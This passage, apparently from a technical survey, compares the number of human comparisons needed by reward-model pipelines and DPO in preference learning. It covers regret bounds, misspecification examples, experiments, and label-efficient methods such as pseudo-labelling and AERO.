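Plain regret can shrink much faster than $1/\sqrt n$ if the best response is better than the others by a fixed minimum gap. Suppose the learner compares two responses $n$ times and picks the one that wins more often. If the better response has a gap of $\Delta$ and wins each comparison with probability $p$, Hoeffding's inequality gives

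$$\text{regret}\le\Delta\,e^{-n(2p-1)^2/2}$$

With a gap of 1, the chance of choosing wrongly is below 1% after 44 comparisons and below 0.003% after 100. The policy chooses correctly as long as the order is right, and after enough comparisons, only an extremely unlikely run of labels would reverse that order.

The exponential rate is compatible with the $1/\sqrt n$ bound because that bound allows for the worst possible gap. For $n$ comparisons, the formula above reaches its maximum of about $1.2/\sqrt n$ when the gap is about $2/\sqrt n$. The rate is still exponential when the gap is small, but the exponent is roughly proportional to the square of the gap, so a gap of 0.1 takes around 3,700 comparisons to reach the 1% level.

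A minimum gap doesn't guarantee an exponential rate for a neural network trained on many prompts. The argument for that rate requires accurate estimates on every prompt. The learner can get these when there are a few prompts with many comparisons each, or when reward depends on a few known features. Most theorems for richer classes bound only the average squared error. The learner chooses wrongly on a prompt with gap $\Delta$ only if its estimate of the difference is off by at least $\Delta$, so the regret there is at most the squared error divided by $\Delta$. With a minimum gap, this gives a rate of $1/n$.

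Zhan and colleagues use a weaker condition when people compare single actions. The probability that a competing action comes within $\alpha$ of the best action without tying it must be at most $(\alpha/\alpha_0)^m$, for some constants $\alpha_0$ and $m$. Splitting the prompts by whether this gap is small or large then gives a regret of order $n^{-(1+m)/(2+m)}$ when the average squared error is of order $1/n$. The rate improves from $n^{-1/2}$ at $m=0$ toward $n^{-1}$ as $m$ grows.

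Free text is unlikely to have a minimum gap, because almost any good answer has a slightly worse paraphrase. A multiple-choice question with one right answer is more likely to have one. A minimum gap doesn't in general give an exponential rate for the penalised objective, because the optimum of that objective depends on the sizes of the rewards as well as their order.

### The guarantees compared

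The table shows how each guarantee depends on the target regret $\varepsilon$, leaving out constants, logarithms and the factors for coverage and reward range. It includes DRPO (the doubly robust method) and MinMaxDB (the live algorithm with a regression oracle) for comparison. DRPO's rate assumes that the errors in its two estimated models are negligible. MinMaxDB's rate is for a finite class and refers to average regret during training.

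| Method | Data | Preference assumption | Coverage | Objective | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FREEHAND | Fixed | Known link | Target policy, whole trajectories | Plain reward | $1/\varepsilon^2$ |
| χPO | Fixed | Bradley–Terry | Target policy, whole responses | Plain reward | $1/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Reward model, analysed by Jia and colleagues | Fixed, from one Markov policy | Bradley–Terry | All policies, single steps | Plain reward | $1/\varepsilon^2$ |
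| DPO, analysed by Jia and colleagues | Fixed, from one Markov policy | Bradley–Terry | All policies, single steps | Penalised reward | $1/\varepsilon^2$ |
| OPAC | Fixed, from one Markov policy | Bradley–Terry | Best policy, single steps | Plain reward | $1/\varepsilon^2$ |
| DRPO | Fixed | General preferences | All policies, whole responses | Win rate against the reference | $1/\varepsilon^2$ |
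| MinMaxDB | Live | General preferences in a known class | None, but few options | Win rate against any policy | $1/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Greedy sampling | Fixed or live | Bradley–Terry or general preferences | Follows from the KL penalty | Penalised objective, fixed $\beta$ | $1/\varepsilon$ |
| Majority vote | Repeated comparisons of the same pair | Better response wins with probability at least $p>\tfrac12$ | Both responses | Plain reward | $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ |

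## Separate reward model or direct policy learning: which needs fewer comparisons

These guarantees rest on different assumptions and measure different kinds of regret, so they can't show whether DPO needs more comparisons than the reward-model pipeline. A fairer test would use the same data for both methods and change one assumption at a time, starting from a case where they produce the same policy.

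### When both methods solve the same problem

Suppose each response has a list of features $\psi(x,y)$, and both methods use the features linearly:

$$r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\,\theta^\top\psi(x,y),\qquad \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\theta^\top\psi(x,y)}$$

Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, note that the true parameter $\theta$ is the same for both methods in this setting, so neither needs more comparisons than the other. Both have the score gap $\beta\theta^\top\big(\psi(x,y_w)-\psi(x,y_l)\big)$, because the scaling constant cancels in DPO's. They therefore minimise the same logistic loss and get the same estimate $\hat\theta$ from any dataset. The pipeline's policy stage then multiplies $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ by $e^{\hat r/\beta}$, which gives DPO's policy.

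Suppose the only feature for the egg prompt is how specific the answer is, with a value of 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. If A beats B in 73 of 100 comparisons and $\beta=1$, both methods estimate $\hat\theta=\log(73/27)\approx0.99$ and give A a probability of 0.53.

This equality has four premises:

- The reward model and the policy can express the same score gaps.
- Both methods learn from the same comparisons.
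- Both use the same loss and the same penalties on their parameters.
- The policy stage finds the exact optimum, with the same $\beta$ and reference policy.

If only the last premise fails, for example because PPO stops early, the pipeline gets a worse policy from an equally good reward estimate. The remedy is more computation rather than more labels. If any of the other three fails, the number of comparisons a method needs can change, or no number may be enough.

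### Counting features

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, let the reward depend linearly on $d_R$ features and the policy on $d_P$ features. The policy features must be rich enough to express the reward. For rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out coverage factors and logarithms, their bounds on plain regret are of order

$$\text{pipeline: }\ \beta L+\sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}}\qquad\qquad\text{DPO: }\ \beta L+\frac{d_P}{\beta n}$$

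where $L$ is again the KL divergence of the best policy from the reference. If developers choose $\beta$ in proportion to $\sqrt{d_P/n}$, DPO's bound becomes of order $\sqrt{d_P/n}$ for a fixed $L$. The number of comparisons then grows with $d_R$ for the pipeline and with $d_P$ for DPO. With 100 reward features and 1,000 policy features, DPO's bound requires ten times as many. Nika and colleagues expect the difference to matter most in many-step tasks, where a simple reward can call for a complicated policy.

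They also compare the methods when $d_R=d_P=d$ and conclude that DPO does better with large samples. For $\beta=0.1$ and $d=1{,}000$, the second term in DPO's bound becomes smaller than the corresponding term for the pipeline after 100,000 comparisons. But if the features and $\beta$ are the same, the two formulas describe the same policy, so this advantage comes from how the bounds were proved. The pipeline's penalised regret also shrinks as $1/n$ when $\beta$ is fixed, because a small reward error barely affects the penalised objective. The lower bound they use for the pipeline, from Zhu and colleagues, applies to every method that learns from the same data, including DPO.

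They favour the reward-model pipeline when the sample size $n$ is smaller than $d$, which they consider usual for language models. But $\sqrt{d/n}$ is then greater than 1, ignoring constants. Regret can't exceed 1 when rewards lie between 0 and 1, so neither bound is informative in that case.

If the linear class can't represent the true reward and its best approximation is off by up to $\epsilon$, the pipeline's bound increases by $2\epsilon$, however many comparisons there are. DPO's bound increases by the smaller of $2\epsilon$ and a term of order $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\theta^*}\,\|\,\pi_\beta)$, where $\pi_{\theta^*}$ is the best available policy for the penalised objective. Nika and colleagues propose shrinking $\beta$ as the dataset grows so that this term vanishes.

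That works only if the KL divergence stays bounded, which they assume. Suppose a policy can't distinguish A from B in the egg example. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the best available policy gives A with probability 0.4 and B with probability 0.6, while $\pi_\beta$'s probability of giving A approaches 1. The KL divergence grows like $0.6/\beta$, so the extra term approaches 0.6, which is the reward lost by giving B 60% of the time.

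Separate bounds cover computation. With $n$ comparisons, the error from imperfect reward fitting falls by a factor of $e$ in about $n$ steps of gradient descent, while DPO's error takes about $n/\beta$ steps to fall by the same factor. For 10,000 comparisons and $\beta=0.1$, that is about 10,000 steps for reward fitting and 100,000 for DPO. The pipeline's policy stage adds only a few steps, but each one averages over every possible response, which isn't feasible for text.

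### Errors that more labels can't remove

Shi and colleagues separate errors caused by what the models can represent from errors caused by limited data. To isolate the first kind, they assume unlimited comparisons and exact optimisation, and they measure success by the penalised objective.

One of their examples has three responses (short, medium and long), which the reference policy gives equally often. The short and long responses each have a reward of 12, the medium response has a reward of 0, and $\beta=1$. A restricted policy can only shift probability towards shorter or longer responses, and can make one extreme at most $e^4\approx55$ times as likely as the other. The medium response's score is always halfway between the other two. A restricted reward model also scores responses by length alone. The table gives the value of the penalised objective for each combination.

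| Reward model | Policy | Pipeline | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | Unrestricted | 11.6 | 11.6 |
| Unrestricted | Length only | 9.9 | 8.0 |
| Length only | Unrestricted | 8.0 | 11.6 |
| Length only | Length only | 8.0 | 8.0 |

In the second row, the pipeline learns the true rewards and then finds that tilting strongly in either direction makes the medium answer rarer. In DPO's comparisons, the short answer beats the medium one as often as the long answer does. These wins push the policy in opposite directions and cancel out, so DPO returns the reference policy. In the third row, the restricted reward model makes the mistake that DPO made in the second, while DPO benefits from the richer class.

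Shi and colleagues prove that the reward-model pipeline does at least as well as DPO when only the policy class is too limited, and no better than DPO when only the reward class is. If both are too limited but can express the same score gaps, the methods tie. When one class contains the other and neither is adequate, either method can win. Some of the examples that prove this last point are artificial. In one, the pipeline wins because the error in its only available reward function happens to lead to a better policy. In another, a richer reward class makes the pipeline worse, but by only about 0.000005.

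### When fresh comparisons help DPO

Online DPO collects new comparisons between responses from the current policy, but this doesn't help a restricted policy in the example above. Shi and colleagues prove this for PILAF, a sampling method designed to make online DPO's updates resemble those of the true objective. PILAF's approximation can also fail when rewards vary widely. If DPO's estimated gaps are off by up to 1, the limit on the relative error in its loss is about 0.6 for a reward range of 0.4, but about 14 for a range of 4.

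Fresh comparisons do help if the short answer's reward is 24, the long answer's is 12 and the medium answer's is 0, and both the policy and the reward model are limited to length. The pipeline and ordinary DPO can't order every pair correctly, so they compromise and reach the same policy, with a penalised value of about 15.6. Online DPO increasingly favours the short answer, so its new comparisons include the long answer less often. The misordered pair of long and medium answers therefore has less influence, and the policy moves to the maximum tilt, with a value of about 20.3.

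This improvement uses new labels as well as a different algorithm. A reward-model pipeline could also collect new comparisons and refit its reward model. The example allows unlimited labels, so it doesn't show that online DPO needs fewer.

### Which pairs the labellers see

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee describe DPO as a misspecified estimator, meaning one whose set of possible answers does not include the truth, in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2026). Shi and colleagues describe their work as a geometric account of the problem. With unlimited data, DPO selects the preference probabilities closest to the true ones from among those its policies can express. The distance weights each pair by how often it appears in the data.

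The mix of pairs in the data can therefore determine which way a restricted policy tilts. Suppose the short, long and medium answers have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and $\beta=1$. If all three pairs are equally common, length-only DPO tilts towards short answers, and its expected reward is 1.17, compared with 1 for the reference policy. If 90% of comparisons are between long and medium answers and 5% are from each of the other two pairs, DPO tilts towards long answers instead. Its expected reward is 0.87, and more labels in the same proportions won't improve it.

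An unrestricted reward model recovers the correct gaps from either dataset. The pipeline can then choose the best length-only policy, which has an expected reward of 1.42. A length-only reward model would fail in the same way as DPO. Misspecification therefore comes from using a restricted class, and it affects DPO whenever the policy class is restricted.

### A reward that is simpler than the policy

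Even when the policy class and the reward class both contain the right answer, finding it may take more comparisons in one class than in the other. Shi and colleagues show this for text generated one token at a time. A policy's choice of first token has to account for the rest of the text, while a reward model can score the first token separately.

For example, suppose token X earns nothing itself, but the reference policy follows it equally often with a token worth 2 and a token worth 0. Token Y earns 1, and everything that can follow it is worth 0. A reward model can learn these numbers as they are. With $\beta=1$, the best policy must instead act as if X were worth

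$$\log\big(\tfrac12e^2+\tfrac12e^0\big)\approx1.43$$

and Y were worth 1. The figure of 1.43 combines the rewards of later tokens with the reference policy's habits.

Their formal example has two tokens and $d$ features. The first token's own reward depends on only $k$ of these features, but the value of what follows depends on many more. The reward model therefore has to find a sparse list of numbers, meaning one that is mostly zeros, while DPO has to learn a dense one. Both methods receive the correct parameter for the second token, and in every response in the data the second token repeats the first. For $n$ comparisons, the mean squared errors in the estimated reward gaps are of these orders:

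| Method | Squared error |
|---|---|
| Reward model limited to $k$ nonzero parameters | $k\log d/n$ |
| Reward model with a penalty on the sum of absolute parameters | $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$ |
| DPO | $d/n$ |

The limited reward model needs fewer comparisons when $k\log d$ is well below $d$. With $d = 1{,}000$ features, of which $k = 10$ matter, $k\log d$ is about 69, so DPO needs about 14 times as many comparisons for the same error, ignoring constants. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which effective reward models used between 4.2% and 7.5% of their parameters. If the same share of 4,096 features mattered, the limited reward model would reduce the number of comparisons by a factor of only 1.6 to 2.9.

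The method that achieves the best rate is also impractical because, in general, it may have to search every set of $k$ features, and there are about $10^{23}$ ways to choose ten from 1,000. The penalised reward model is easier to fit, but its bound beats DPO's rate only up to about 14,500 comparisons in this example. The proof that DPO can't do better than $d/n$ applies only from about 7 million comparisons, again ignoring constants. These ranges don't overlap, so the theorem doesn't prove that the penalised reward model beats DPO at any sample size.

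The lower bound also treats DPO's dense parameter as entirely unknown. In the construction, a learner could calculate the dense part from the reference policy, the features and the second token's parameter, which both methods receive. It could then search for a sparse correction and match the reward model's rate. This is unrealistic for long texts because it requires averaging over all continuations. But it means the reward model's advantage depends on how easily a learner can express the assumption of simplicity, rather than on extra information in the labels.

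Reducing the reward error doesn't necessarily improve the policy by the same amount. For the penalised regret, the upper bound for the limited reward model is of order $\sqrt{kd\log d/n}$, and the lower bound for DPO is of order $d^2/n$. With the same numbers, these bounds prove an advantage for the reward-model pipeline only between about 7 million and 14 million comparisons. Above that range, the pipeline's upper bound is larger than DPO's lower bound, so the theorem no longer determines which is better. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems don't directly extend to three or more tokens.

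### Checking and generating

The two-token example supports a broader argument by Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2026). According to Shi and colleagues' summary, a reward model helps when the true reward is simpler than the policies that maximise it and the reward class makes that reward easier to learn. Fitting the reward first then narrows the search for a policy.

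Checking an answer can be easier than generating one. For example, confirming that $89\times97=8{,}633$ takes one multiplication, but finding those factors from 8,633 takes more work. A learner that can check answers can practise on new numbers without asking a labeller about each attempt.

A reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons used to fit it, which seems to conflict with this argument. Swamy and colleagues accept that reward fitting can only lose information, and prove that the two methods perform equally well when the reward and policy classes match. Fitting a reward first may still help because it rules out policies that aren't optimal for any simple reward. Suppose there are 1,000 candidate reward functions and $10^{12}$ candidate policies. In a typical bound for a finite class, the number of comparisons depends on the natural logarithm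 of the number of candidates, which is 6.9 for the rewards and 27.6 for the policies. The reward learner would therefore need about a quarter as many comparisons, other things being equal.

DPO could get the same saving in comparisons if it searched only the 1,000 policies that are optimal for those rewards, but it is hard to identify them without first solving 1,000 reinforcement-learning problems. The reward-model pipeline avoids this by choosing a reward function first and solving only the problem for that reward. It therefore uses computation and sampled responses to reduce the number of labels it needs.

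This saving depends on the reward model learning a simple rule. A large network may instead learn to favour length or confident wording, which can also explain many labels. Some tasks have no simple check. To judge a claim about an obscure historical event, a reward model may need the same knowledge as the policy that made it.

### The experimental evidence

Shi and colleagues tested their predictions with GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) on prompts from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset. In the tests that restricted the policy or the reward model, another GPT-2 model trained to judge harmlessness supplied the true reward. They restricted the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its output and last block.

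Over three runs, the reward-model pipeline did better than online DPO when the reward model was perfect and the policy was restricted. Online DPO did better when only the reward model was restricted, and also when both were. The researchers think the reward model was especially weak in the latter case. The pipeline's advantage grew as the reward multiplier rose from 0.4 to 1 to 4, as the analysis of PILAF predicts. These tests can't measure how many labels the pipeline saves, because in some of them it had access to a perfect reward model.

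In a separate test of data efficiency, the researchers fitted ordinary reward models and DPO models to between 1,000 and 9,000 comparisons, labelled for which answer was better or safer. The ordinary reward models did better than the DPO models as the number of comparisons fell. Both kinds reached at least 85% accuracy on the training data, so the difference wasn't simply a failure to fit it. But the test evaluated the learned rewards, and a pipeline would still have to derive a policy from its reward model.

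Shi and colleagues interpret several larger studies in the same way. They attribute DPO's lead over PPO in one of Rafailov and colleagues' original tests to the weakness of PPO's reward model, a version of GPT-2 Large trained for only three epochs. In other studies they cite, PPO does better than DPO when the reward model is good. These studies weren't designed to isolate the four premises, so differences in tuning and data may also explain their results.

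### Using unlabelled pairs to reduce variance

A hybrid can keep DPO's policy loss and use a separate preference model to get more from each label. Let $Z$ be 1 if the labeller prefers the first response and 0 otherwise, and let $z$ be the policy's score for the first response minus its score for the second. DPO's loss is then

$$\log(1+e^z)-Zz$$

Only the last term contains the label. Suppose a preference model predicts $\hat g$ as the probability that $Z=1$. Developers can average $\log(1+e^z)-\hat gz$ over all pairs, including those without labels, then subtract the average of $(Z-\hat g)z$ over the labelled pairs. If the labelled pairs are a random sample and the preference model learned from other data, the result is right on average even when $\hat g$ is wrong. The doubly robust method of Xu and colleagues applies the same kind of correction to win rates. In the egg example, with a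 correct preference model, importance weighting needed about 4.5 times as many comparisons to match its precision.

How much a preference model reduces the number of labels needed depends on why the labels vary. Suppose a policy wins 90% of comparisons on half the prompts and 10% on the other half. The variance of one label is 0.25, of which 0.16 comes from differences between prompts and 0.09 from disagreement among labellers. A perfect preference model with unlimited unlabelled pairs can remove the variance between prompts, which cuts the number of labels needed to estimate the overall win rate by 64%. If the win rates are 60% and 40% instead, the variance between prompts is only 0.01, and the reduction is 4%. These percentages exclude the labels used to train the preference model, which also count toward the total.

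### Letting a model supply the labels

Developers can also use pseudo-labelling, in which a model's predictions serve as labels for new responses. If a reward model supplies the preference probabilities and DPO fits them exactly, the differences between the policy's scores equal the differences between the reward model's scores. The resulting policy is the same as the pipeline's, but trained with DPO instead of PPO. The number of human comparisons needed still depends on the reward model, and the policy learns the reward model's mistakes.

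A policy can't learn anything from pairs labelled with its own predicted probabilities. DPO's average update to a score gap $z$ is proportional to the label probability minus $\sigma(z)$, which is zero here because the label probability is $\sigma(z)$. Converting the predictions to definite wins and losses does change the policy, but discards information about the size of the gap. If people prefer A to B 73% of the time and the model labels every such pair as a win for A, DPO keeps widening the gap as if the preference were unanimous.

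### Asking people only about uncertain prompts

Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026), in *AERO*, combine pseudo-labels with a rule for deciding which prompts need a real label. Asghari and colleagues choose an uncertain pair of responses for each prompt, whereas AERO can skip a prompt's human label altogether. Each round has four steps:

1. The current policy gives 20 responses to every prompt in a batch. Each member of an ensemble of reward models votes for the best response.
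2. The algorithm calculates the entropy of the votes, which is zero if all the members agree and higher if they are divided. It uses the spread of these values to split the batch into prompts with high and low disagreement.
3. For a prompt with high disagreement, a labeller compares one member's favourite response with another response whose relative reward is uncertain. For a prompt with low disagreement, the ensemble labels the pair about which it is most confident.
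4. DPO trains the policy on both kinds of label. The reward models train only on the labeller's choices, so they don't learn from their own guesses.

With ten reward models, for example, a unanimous vote has an entropy of 0 and a five–five split has an entropy of 0.69. AERO also calculates the entropy of each model's prediction and discards pairs for which the average exceeds 0.6, because these predictions are close to a coin flip and the labels would mostly reflect noise. A single prediction exceeds that level when its probability is between roughly 0.29 and 0.71. AERO keeps pairs on which the models make confident but conflicting predictions, because their average entropy is low.

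Singhal and colleagues compared AERO with online DPO and with SEA, an earlier method that also mixes real and model-generated labels. The table gives each method's final length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 and the number of labels it requested.

| Model | Online DPO | SEA | AERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 12.9% (64,000) | 14.2% (45,300) | 15.3% (31,500) |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8.8% (64,000) | 11.5% (45,300) | 11.7% (27,300) |
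| Llama 3 8B | 40.5% (38,400) | 44.4% (27,300) | 44.4% (18,300) |

AERO used 30% to 40% fewer labels than SEA and performed at least as well. Its win rate was clearly higher only for Qwen. For the smaller Llama model, the difference is well within the standard errors, and the 8-billion-parameter results come from a single run.

The researchers matched the methods by number of labels rather than by computation. With 27,300 labels on the smaller Llama model, AERO completed 500 rounds of training, while online DPO, which requests 128 labels per round, would have completed about 213. AERO also samples 20 responses per prompt, while online DPO needs only two. The researchers say AERO and SEA need similar amounts of computation, so the comparison with SEA is fairer in this respect.

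To help separate the effect of choosing prompts from that of extra training, the researchers also tested a version of the algorithm that differed only in choosing prompts for the labeller at random, while sending the same average share. AERO had a higher average win rate at every number of labels they compared, and did better overall in each of three paired runs. Choosing uncertain prompts therefore seems to help beyond the effect of training on more pseudo-labels.

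The labels in these experiments came from a reward model, not people, and always favoured the response with the higher score. This helps AERO's pseudo-labels, which are also definite choices, and makes one label per comparison enough. Human labellers often disagree, so the ensemble would have to learn from noisier data, and its members could agree on a wrong answer. AERO wouldn't send such a prompt to a labeller, because it measures disagreement between members rather than error.
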